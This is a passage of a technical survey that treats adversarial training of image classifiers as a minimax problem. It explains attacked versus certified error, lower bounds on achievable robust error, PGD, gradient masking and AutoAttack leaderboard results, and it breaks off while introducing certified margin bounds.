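# Adversarial training as a minimax problem, and lower bounds on the best achievable robust error

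## The minimax problem and the bounds around its value

Adversarial training is a way of fitting classifiers so that they still answer correctly when someone tampers slightly with their inputs. A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "pig". Image classifiers label ordinary photographs well but often do very badly on altered ones. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides, show a network that labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, then "airliner" with 99% confidence after they add a faint pattern of noise scaled by 0.005. The two pictures look the same to a person. An attacker can find this noise, which is not random, by adjusting the picture in whatever direction makes the network's answer worse.

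Adversarial training sets up a game with two players. The first picks a classifier, and the second, the adversary, then alters each input by a limited amount to make that classifier fail. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The first player tries to minimize the loss that the adversary tries to maximize, so this is a minimax problem. Most work in the field tries to find better classifiers, but we can also ask how well any classifier could do. If the adversary can make inputs from two classes identical, no amount of training will enable a classifier to tell them apart, and it would be useful to know this before training one.

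### Inputs, budgets and losses

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. Two image collections come up often. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs, each a list of 3,072 numbers, divided equally among ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks.

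A perturbation is a list of changes to those numbers, and a norm measures its size. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, so under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ the adversary cannot change any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$ (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). The limit $\varepsilon$ is the adversary's budget (some authors write $\beta$), and the points within $\varepsilon$ of an input form its $\varepsilon$-ball.

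The size of a budget is meaningful only when its norm is specified. On MNIST, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 permits changes of $\ell_2$ length up to $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$, because the adversary may change every pixel. An $\ell_2$ budget of 8.4 also permits changes that the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids, such as turning seventy pixels from black to white. Neither norm accurately models what people notice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, defends them on the more modest ground that they make the adversary's power explicit.

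The classifiers in this theory are usually soft. Given an input $x$ and $K$ possible classes, a soft classifier returns probabilities $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ that add up to one. A hard classifier is the special case that puts all its probability on one label. If the true label is $y$, the 0-1 loss is $1 - f_y(x)$. This is the chance of a wrong answer if the classifier draws its label at random with the stated probabilities, so for a hard classifier it is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log f_y(x)$. If the true label gets probability 0.8, the 0-1 loss is 0.2 and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.22, but if it gets probability 0.01, they are 0.99 and about 4.6. People mostly train networks on cross-entropy but report 0-1 loss, which they call error. The rest of this section uses 0-1 loss.

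Allowing soft classifiers can lower the best achievable robust error. Take three equally common examples with three different labels, placed so that the adversary can move any two of them to a common point but never all three. A hard classifier must choose one label at each of the three meeting points. It protects an example only if it chooses that example's label at both of the points the example can reach, so it can protect at most one of the three, and its error is at least 2/3. A soft classifier can split its probability evenly between the two labels at each meeting point, which gives every example an even chance of a correct answer and an error of 1/2. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, describe probabilistic classifiers as typically unavoidable once there are more than two classes and an adversary.

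### The game and its value

The best result open to the first player is

$$V^* \;=\; \inf_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\; \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. Fix a classifier $f$ and one example $x$ with its label $y$. The supremum searches the $\varepsilon$-ball around $x$ for the altered input $x'$ with the highest loss $\ell$. The expectation averages that worst loss over examples drawn from the distribution of the data. The infimum then searches over classifiers for the one with the lowest average. (Infimum and supremum are the minimum and maximum, with allowance for cases where the best value is approachable but not attainable.)

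The order of play favours the adversary, who moves second, knows the classifier and the true label, and can perturb each example differently. If the classifier is soft, the adversary knows its probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw. The adversary can change the input but not its true label, so a perturbed picture of a pig is still labelled as a pig.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formulation central to the study of neural networks, though they trace its history in robust optimisation back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They pointed out that the inner maximisation is the problem of attacking a given network and the outer minimisation is the problem of training a robust one, two problems that researchers had been studying separately. Adversarial training alternates between them, running an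 approximate attack on each batch of training images and then adjusting the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack is commonly projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and returns to the permitted ball after each step.

This procedure approximates the formula in several places. The attack may miss the worst point in the ball, and the weight updates may produce a mediocre network. The search covers only networks of one architecture, and the average is over a finite training set instead of the whole distribution. So the loss at the end of training is not $V^*$, and we can't tell from the training run how far off it is.

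Remove the outer minimisation and what remains is a property of a single classifier, its robust risk:

$$R(f) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

For a hard classifier under 0-1 loss, this is the robust error, the share of examples for which at least one permitted perturbation produces a wrong label. It is at least as large as the ordinary error, because the adversary can leave an input unchanged. It never falls as the budget grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one.

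The optimal value $V^*$ is the smallest robust risk that any measurable classifier can reach. Measurability is a technical condition that makes the average well defined, and it excludes practically no classifier that anyone could write down. With a budget of zero, $V^*$ is the Bayes error, the lowest error possible on unaltered inputs, which may exceed zero if some inputs are ambiguous.

### Two chains of inequalities

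For a large network, $R(f)$ usually can't be computed exactly either. The ball around each image contains infinitely many points, and the loss rises and falls across it in no simple pattern. Researchers therefore bound $R(f)$ from above and below.

An attack supplies, for each example, one point $\hat{x}$ in the ball. The attacked error is the error of the classifier on those points. Since the supremum is at least as large as the loss at any particular point,

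$$\ell\big(f(\hat{x}),y\big) \;\le\; \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

for every example, and averaging both sides shows that the attacked error is at most $R(f)$. Nothing in the argument depends on how the attack works. A brilliant attack and a random one both satisfy it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary testing, where the error on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the true error. An attacked error is biased, always downwards. They call the shortfall the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and warn that it can be large.

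A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the correct label at every point of the ball around a particular example. Most such proofs use a relaxation of the network, a simpler description that covers every output the network could produce and perhaps some it could not, so a proof can fail on an example that is safe. The certified error counts every example without a proof as an error, which makes it an upper bound on $R(f)$. In an early example, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) reports an MNIST classifier with a provable error below 5.8% against any $\ell_\infty$ change smaller than 0.1. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes certified accuracy, which is one minus the certified error, and accuracy on unaltered inputs as the two standard measures for such networks.

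Together these give the first chain:

$$\text{attacked error} \;\le\; R(f) \;\le\; \text{certified error}.$$

The examples fall into three groups: those the attack broke, those proved safe, and those still undecided. The attacked error includes only the broken examples, and the certified error also includes the undecided ones.

The second chain concerns the optimum. Since $V^*$ is the infimum of $R(f)$ over all classifiers, it cannot exceed the robust risk of any one of them. Below it sits the dual lower bound $D$, a number that somebody has proved to be no larger than $V^*$, typically by exhibiting a plan for the adversary that would hurt every classifier at least that much. So for every classifier $f$,

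$$D \;\le\; V^* \;\le\; R(f).$$

Both chains contain $R(f)$, so the certified error can be added to the end of the second chain, which makes it an upper bound on $V^*$ as well as on $R(f)$. The attacked error cannot be placed in the second chain, because the inequalities establish only that it and $V^*$ are both at most $R(f)$, not which of the two is larger.

A network's attacked error can be larger or smaller than $V^*$. For example, if the classes are so far apart that some classifier makes no errors within the budget, $V^*$ is 0, but an undefended network that misclassifies almost every image under attack has an attacked error near 1. If the budget is instead so large that no classifier can beat guessing among ten classes, $V^*$ is 0.9, but a good network may have an attacked error of perhaps 0.01 when the attack returns every image unchanged.

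Much of the confusion over the direction of these bounds comes from reporting accuracy instead of error. Accuracy is one minus error, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to tailor attacks to the defence "to give an upper bound of robustness". This is an upper bound because true robust accuracy is no higher than the accuracy measured under an attack. Uesato and colleagues state the same fact in terms of error when they write that any adversary gives a lower bound on the true adversarial risk.

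In both versions the bound applies to the network under test, not to $V^*$. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy against their iterative attack, so its attacked error was 54%. That figure is guaranteed to be an upper bound on $V^*$, the best achievable error, only if the attack was exact, meaning that it found a wrong answer wherever one existed. In that case the attacked error equals $R(f)$, which cannot be lower than $V^*$.

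### One distribution, three numbers

In a hypothetical example, there is a proven dual lower bound of 0.12, and a network $f$ has an attacked error of 0.30 and a certified error of 0.55. All three numbers are for the same distribution, norm, budget and loss, and have no sampling error.

| Quantity | As error | As accuracy | Bound on $R(f)$ | Bound on $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual lower bound $D$ | 0.12 | 0.88 | at least 0.12 | at least 0.12 |
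| Attacked error of $f$ | 0.30 | 0.70 | at least 0.30 | none |
| Certified error of $f$ | 0.55 | 0.45 | at most 0.55 | at most 0.55 |

The attack broke 30% of the examples, the verifier proved 45% safe, and 25% remain undecided. The network's robust error is therefore between 0.30 and 0.55, and $V^*$ is between 0.12 and 0.55. If $V^*$ is 0.12, the robust error of $f$ is at least 18 percentage points higher than that of the best possible classifier. $V^*$ could also be 0.40, which is above the attacked error and would mean that at least 10% of the examples are undecided ones that are vulnerable but that the attack missed.

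A second network with a certified error of 0.40 would lower the upper bound on $V^*$ from 0.55 to 0.40, even if it had nothing in common with $f$. A better plan for the adversary could raise the lower bound of 0.12. A stronger attack on $f$ would change neither bound. If it raised the attacked error to 0.50, the robust error of $f$ would be known to lie between 0.50 and 0.55, but $V^*$ could still be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.55.

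Now suppose that the evaluators of $f$ had reported an attacked error of 0.08. $R(f)$ is at least 0.12 by the second chain, so the attack missed a successful perturbation for at least 4% of the examples. We can conclude this without seeing the network, the attack or the code. However, a reported error can pass this test and still be far too low, as 0.13 would be here.

A certified error of 0.08 would contradict the lower bound. Either the certificate or the bound would have a mistake in its proof, or the two would apply to different problems, such as ones with different perturbation budgets.

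### Catching a weak attack

This kind of check needs a valid lower bound on the robust error, and the simplest one is almost trivial. Carlini and colleagues observe that with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 an adversary can turn any image into a solid grey square, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the midpoint. A classifier must then predict the classes with the same probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$, whatever the original image was. If class $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the data, the classifier's accuracy on grey squares is $\sum_i p_i q_i$, which cannot exceed the largest $p_i$. With ten equally common classes, the robust error is therefore at least 0.9. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a robust error of exactly 0.9, so the bound equals the optimal value for this budget.

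The same authors give a rougher limit for MNIST in the $\ell_2$ norm. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so they regard claims of robustness beyond that distance as infeasible. Some error is already unavoidable at half that distance. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from the observation that if the adversary can make two examples from different classes indistinguishable, any classifier gets at most one of them right. With a budget of 4.5, the adversary can move either of two images at distance 9 to their midpoint. How much error such conflicts force depends on how they overlap.

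*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines SABRE, a defence published at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading computer security conference. The SABRE paper reported an accuracy of about 92.66% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. No classifier can do better than guess at that budget, because an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. This limit is familiar enough that Carlini left the explanation to GPT-4, a language model, which identified the problem from a screenshot and an evaluation checklist. The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. After Carlini corrected one line, SABRE's measured robust accuracy fell to 0%.

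The robust error reported for SABRE also fell below a simpler lower bound, the network's own error without an attack. On a dataset of spoken commands, the SABRE paper reports 83.57% accuracy without an attack and 95.68% under a 20-step attack, or errors of 16.43% and 4.32%. An adversary can always leave the input unchanged, so an attack that lowers the error is not finding the worst case. This check needs no theory of optimal classifiers, but it can expose only attacks that are weaker than no attack at all.

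A lower bound on robust error can expose more false claims of robustness when it is higher. Evaluators of CIFAR-10 networks usually use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, about 0.03, which is too small to turn a photograph of a ship into a grey square. A lower bound for such budgets therefore has to come from the distances between images of different classes.

### What testing one network cannot settle

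Suppose a team trains a network and finds, by an exact attack, that its robust error is 0.40. This measurement doesn't show why the error is so high. The architecture may be too small, the optimisation may have stalled, or there may be too little training data. The perturbation budget may also be so large that the classes overlap, making a lower error impossible. Finding a network with a robust error of 0.20 would prove that 0.20 is achievable, but even a thousand networks that failed to get below 0.40 would not prove that 0.40 is the limit, since the next one might succeed.

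A floor that holds for every classifier can supply the missing half. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, give the reason in one line of algebra. Write $\mathcal{F}_{\text{all}}$ for the set of all measurable soft classifiers and $\mathcal{F}$ for any smaller family, such as neural networks of a given design or kernel machines (an older kind of classifier). An infimum over a larger set can only be smaller or equal, so

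$$V^* \;=\; \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{all}}} R(f) \;\le\; \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R(f).$$

Any lower bound on $V^*$ is then also a lower bound on the robust error of every model family, including architectures not yet invented. This is the advantage over earlier bounds for particular kinds of network, which, as García Trillos and colleagues note, may no longer hold when the model changes.

If $D$ were 0.38 in the team's case, further work on the network could gain at most two points, and it would make more sense to reconsider the budget or the data. Bhagoji and colleagues propose the bound as a way to decide whether a budget is big or small for a given dataset. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and training a separate network for each of many budgets takes even more, so García Trillos and colleagues hope that lower bounds that are quick to compute can guide the choice of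 $\varepsilon$ in advance.

A low lower bound is much less informative than a high one. Zero is a valid lower bound for every problem, and a small $D$ may only mean that nobody has yet found a good plan for the adversary. Even if $V^*$ were known exactly, there would be no guarantee that anyone could achieve it in practice. The infimum runs over all measurable rules, including some that could be written down only with complete knowledge of the distribution and that no training procedure would find. García Trillos and colleagues suggest that for networks with billions of parameters, minimizing over all classifiers instead of only those networks may lower the minimum relatively little. That seems plausible as a claim about what such networks can represent, but it doesn't show that training would find the right weights.

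## Evidence from attacks on trained networks

Most published figures for robust accuracy come from attacks, because researchers can attack any network but can prove robustness guarantees for only some. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which adversarial training also uses to generate its training examples. Testing and training therefore often use much the same search, and if that search misses some kind of error, neither stage will detect it.

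### Training against projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues set the pattern in 2017. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$, and write $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ for the cross-entropy loss of a network with weights $\theta$. For CIFAR-10 their $\ell_\infty$ budget was 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attack starts at a random point $x_0$ in the permitted ball, not at the image itself. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. It moves every pixel a fixed distance $\alpha$ in that direction and projects the result back into the ball:

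$$x_{t+1} \;=\; \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \ell_\theta(x_t,y)\Big).$$

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel separately. A pixel with an original value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, steps of size 2 take it to 107 and then to 109, which the projection clips to 108.

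After seven such steps, the training procedure holds the perturbed image $x_7$ fixed and updates the weights as in ordinary training, but using the loss at $x_7$:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(x_7,y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and in practice the update averages over a batch of images. Each time training returns to an image, the attack starts from a new random point and runs against a network whose weights have changed.

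PGD's repeated steps make it a much stronger attack than the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network against FGSM, and it classified 90.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 95.1% of images that FGSM had altered. Its accuracy against PGD was 0.0%, so its robust error was 100%, even though its attacked error under FGSM was only 4.9%. FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network had learned to recognise them, which made the altered images easier to classify than the originals.

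The same network trained against PGD had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. To see whether PGD was missing worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

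### What Danskin's theorem justifies

A weight update changes the network, so it may also change which perturbation is worst. The update above is calculated with $x_7$ held constant, which leaves out this effect. Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which that is legitimate.

For a single example, let $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell_\theta(x+\delta,y)$ be the worst-case loss as a function of the weights, and suppose that the gradient of $\ell$ in $\theta$ is continuous. Then as the weights move in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

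$$\phi'(\theta;h) \;=\; \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} \; h\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(x+\delta,y),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, then $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(x+\delta^*,y)$. An update at the exact and unique worst input is therefore a true gradient step on the robust loss, and a small enough step lowers that loss unless the gradient is zero.

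Mądry and colleagues stated a stronger corollary, that any exact maximiser gives a direction that lowers $\phi$, even if several perturbations tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, present it with a single weight $\theta$, a perturbation $\delta$ between -1 and 1, and a loss of $\theta\delta$. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, and at $\theta=0$ every perturbation ties. With learning rate $\eta$, an update computed at $\delta=1$ moves the weight from 0 to $-\eta$ and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to $\eta$, however small $\eta$ is. The corollary's proof correctly shows that a step along the gradient raises $\phi$, but then assumes that the reverse step lowers it, which can fail where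 $\phi$ has a kink.

A tie can also cause an update to increase the worst-case loss when improvement is possible, unlike in that example, where the weight was already at its best value. Suppose a network has two weights, both zero, and two tied perturbations with losses $\theta_1+2\theta_2$ and $\theta_1-2\theta_2$. A gradient step on the first loss moves the weights to $(-\eta,-2\eta)$. This lowers the first loss to $-5\eta$ but raises the second to $3\eta$, so the worst-case loss rises from $0$ to $3\eta$. Moving to $(-\eta,0)$ would have lowered both losses to $-\eta$.

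Exact ties are presumably rare in real networks, but near-ties seem to be common and cause the same problem when the step is large enough. Cevher's slides show PGD runs that start at different points and end far apart with similar losses, much as Mądry and colleagues had found. Latorre and colleagues propose an update direction based on a correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common rescaling of a network's internal values). PGD training still did better on more typical networks, which they say current theory cannot explain.

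The larger gap between theorem and practice is that PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly. The theorem describes the loss at a true maximum, and if PGD stops at a lower peak, the gradient there may be largely unrelated to $\phi$. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem "does not strictly apply" in this case, though training seems to work well anyway. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a substantially suboptimal solution to the attack can make the weight update misleading.

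Mądry and colleagues answered that if the adversary is restricted to a part of the ball in which the point PGD found is the worst, the theorem applies to the restricted problem. This argument is correct and explains why training makes progress against the perturbations that PGD finds, but it gives no assurance about the rest of the ball. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes adversarial training as optimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Reducing that bound does not necessarily reduce the worst-case loss.

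### How an attack can miss an error

Suppose an example is at 0 on a number line and the adversary can move it anywhere in $[-1,1]$. The classifier is correct everywhere except between 0.70 and 0.75. The loss is flat outside that interval, so if PGD starts there, the gradient is zero and it never moves. It succeeds only if it starts inside the interval.

The example is fully vulnerable, because an adversary who knows about the interval always succeeds. But the interval has length 0.05 and the ball has length 2, so one uniform random start lands in the interval with probability $0.05/2 = 0.025$. At least one of ten independent starts lands in it with probability $1-0.975^{10}$, or about 0.22. If every example in a test set were like this one, the true robust accuracy would be 0%, but an evaluator would report about 97.5% with one start and 78% with ten.

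Blind search is much less likely to succeed on real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and if an error required just two of them to lie in such intervals at once, the vulnerable share of the ball would fall from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,600. Even the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues used would have a 0.90 probability of missing a region that fills a millionth of the ball, if no gradient pointed towards it. PGD works because some gradient usually does point towards such a region, but it could miss errors in networks where none does.

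A more thorough attack can find more errors in the same network. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The error under attack therefore rose from 6.8% to 10.7%.

An attack may also maximise the wrong quantity. PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, but evaluators count misclassifications. Suppose the true label is "pig". At one permitted point, the network gives "pig" a probability of 0.40 and two other labels 0.30 each, so its prediction is correct and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At another, it gives "pig" 0.45 and "airliner" 0.55, so its prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. Between these two points, even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would choose the first and miss the error.

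*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) traces shortcomings of adversarial training to this mismatch. In its reformulation, the attack maximises the margin by which the best-scoring wrong label beats the true one, while the training step still minimises cross-entropy, so the two players' objectives are no longer exactly opposed. An attack that maximised this margin exactly would find an error wherever one existed, but PGD still can't guarantee an exact maximum for a large network. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora) proves that PGD converges for two-layer networks if it maximises a suitable lower bound on the 0-1 loss. The paper's analysis of the whole training procedure also assumes that a flat boundary can separate the classes.

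### Defences that hide the gradient

The flat stretches of the number line are an extreme case of gradient masking, in which a network lacks gradients that would lead an attack to its errors. Masking lowers the attacked error without removing the errors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many defences owed their apparent success to masking. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each was claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence within the norm and budget used in its own paper.

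Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Some included an operation with no useful derivative, such as a preprocessing step meant to clean up the image. Others changed the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Some ran the input through a long optimisation loop, in which the gradient vanished or exploded. Attackers can work around all of these, for example by replacing an operation that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient.

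The new attacks circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partially. They reduced accuracy to 0% for four defences, and to 5% and 9% for two others. Several of these defences had originally been combined with adversarial training, which these figures exclude. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. In principle its accuracy should also have fallen to 0%, but imperfections in the defence made the theoretically optimal attack fail. The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training and did not obfuscate gradients. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues did not invalidate the claims made for it.

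They also listed signs that an attack is failing, most of which are cases where an attack that should be stronger does worse than a weaker one. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't, and a larger budget should never help the defender. With an unlimited budget, every classifier should fail. If random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses, something is wrong with the gradients.

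By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence tested it with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline network without the defence. They contacted the creators of all thirteen, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

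Many of the original evaluations reused, without adaptation, an attack that had broken an earlier defence. In others, the attack maximised a quantity that was a poor proxy for a wrong answer, so even the input that maximised it could have failed to fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those they replaced. They also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often made the network less robust than adversarial training alone did, because the defence weakened the attack used in training.

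One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point barely predicts the loss nearby. The designers intended the defence to defeat gradient-based attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one network with this defence to 0.16%.

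Thirteen out of thirteen isn't an estimate of the share of evaluations in the field that were wrong, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences to illustrate different ideas and included only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. But they reported on every defence they initially selected, so the result doesn't come from discarding the ones that held up.

### AutoAttack and the current record

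*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package meant to make competent evaluation automatic. It runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on margins between scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The evaluator has no settings to tune, so poor tuning can't weaken the evaluation. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for all but one it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

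AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies it to submitted networks and also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, the "best known" accuracy. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

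| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (first place) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | 26.29% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 26.90% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | 35.80% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% | 55.96% |
| Small verifiable network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% | 67.36% |
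| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% | 92.60% |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The record in 2026 is thus an attacked error of 26.29%, which includes the 6.32% of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Bartoldson and colleagues introduced the network in 2024 and used 300 million synthetic images to train it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also names it as the top CIFAR-10 entry. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, counted 98 defended networks on this leaderboard in July 2026, none published after 2024, so a better network may exist that nobody has submitted. The 98 networks had an average accuracy of 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under AutoAttack.

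Robustness on this scale still comes with lower clean accuracy. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50%, almost six points more than the leading robust network. Part of the difference comes from architecture, since the best ordinary classifiers use newer designs. But the defended networks were also 7.59 points less accurate on average than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

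Bunzel ranks networks by their AutoAttack figures and so names the MeanSparse network as the most robust. MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after training, and its creators added it here to the network now in first place. It appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. But when evaluators computed gradients using a smooth approximation to the operation, the technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, the figure dropped to 73.10%. That is below the original network's accuracy, so the apparent gain came from a weaker attack. RobustBench flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, but it did not flag this one.

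### How much the attacks may still miss

Corrections of this size have become unusual, at least on the leaderboard, whereas in 2018 six published defences lost almost all their accuracy under attack. Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, 16 have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack figure. The difference is at most 0.13 percentage points for eleven of them and exceeds two points for only four, namely two networks with MeanSparse, the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All. RobustBench also records that a newer attack from 2024 lowered the accuracy of the leading network for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, from 42.67% to 42.66%, or by about one image in the test set of 10,000.

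This is decent evidence that AutoAttack's estimate of robust error is close to the true value for conventional, adversarially trained networks. The leaderboard entry for Mądry and colleagues also supports this. Their 20-step attack left 45.8% accuracy in 2017, and AutoAttack leaves 44.04% on the leaderboard's version of the network, which also has slightly lower clean accuracy. Years of work on better attacks have therefore found less than two percentage points of additional error.

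The evidence is weaker for other kinds of defence. RobustBench restricts its leaderboard to networks without randomness or an optimisation loop, because such features often only make gradient attacks harder. So AutoAttack's good record there partly reflects how easy those networks are to attack properly. Perhaps nobody has since tried hard to break some of the 82 entries without a correction. Outside the leaderboard, large errors still get through peer review, as SABRE's did in 2024. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic procedure could replace attacks designed by someone who has studied the defence. The maintainers of RobustBench seem to agree, since they invite such attacks and describe them as complementary to AutoAttack.

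For a few networks there is also a certified error, so we can bound the error that attacks missed directly instead of inferring it from past corrections. The small verifiable network in the table has five layers and was trained to make proofs about it easy. AutoAttack leaves it with 32.64% accuracy, and proofs confirm that it is robust on 32.24% of the test images. Its robust error on the test set is therefore between 67.36% and 67.76%, so the attack missed at most 40 of the 10,000 images.

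We can't assume the same closeness for the network in first place. Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are generally hard to verify, and that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Making the small network provably robust also greatly reduces its accuracy, so that it misclassifies more than half of unaltered images.

If AutoAttack underestimates the leading network's robust error by no more than one or two percentage points, that error is at most about 28%, and so is the optimal value $V^*$, apart from sampling error. That would mean about half of the 2017 network's error was avoidable. This seems likely, but it depends on how well AutoAttack searches for adversarial examples. The only proved upper bound on $V^*$ in the table is the small network's certified error of 67.76%, which is higher than the 2017 network's attacked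 error.

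## Evidence from proofs about a single network

A certificate proves that the network makes no mistake at any point in the ball around an image, whereas an attack tests only some of those points. To find a certificate, a program called a verifier estimates how close the network could come to a wrong answer anywhere in the ball, ensuring that any error in the estimate is pessimistic.

### A lower bound on the margin

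A network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin at an input $x'$ is the lead of the true class $y$ over the strongest rival:

$$m(x') \;=\; \min_{i\neq y}\,\big[s_y(x') - s_i(x')\big].$$

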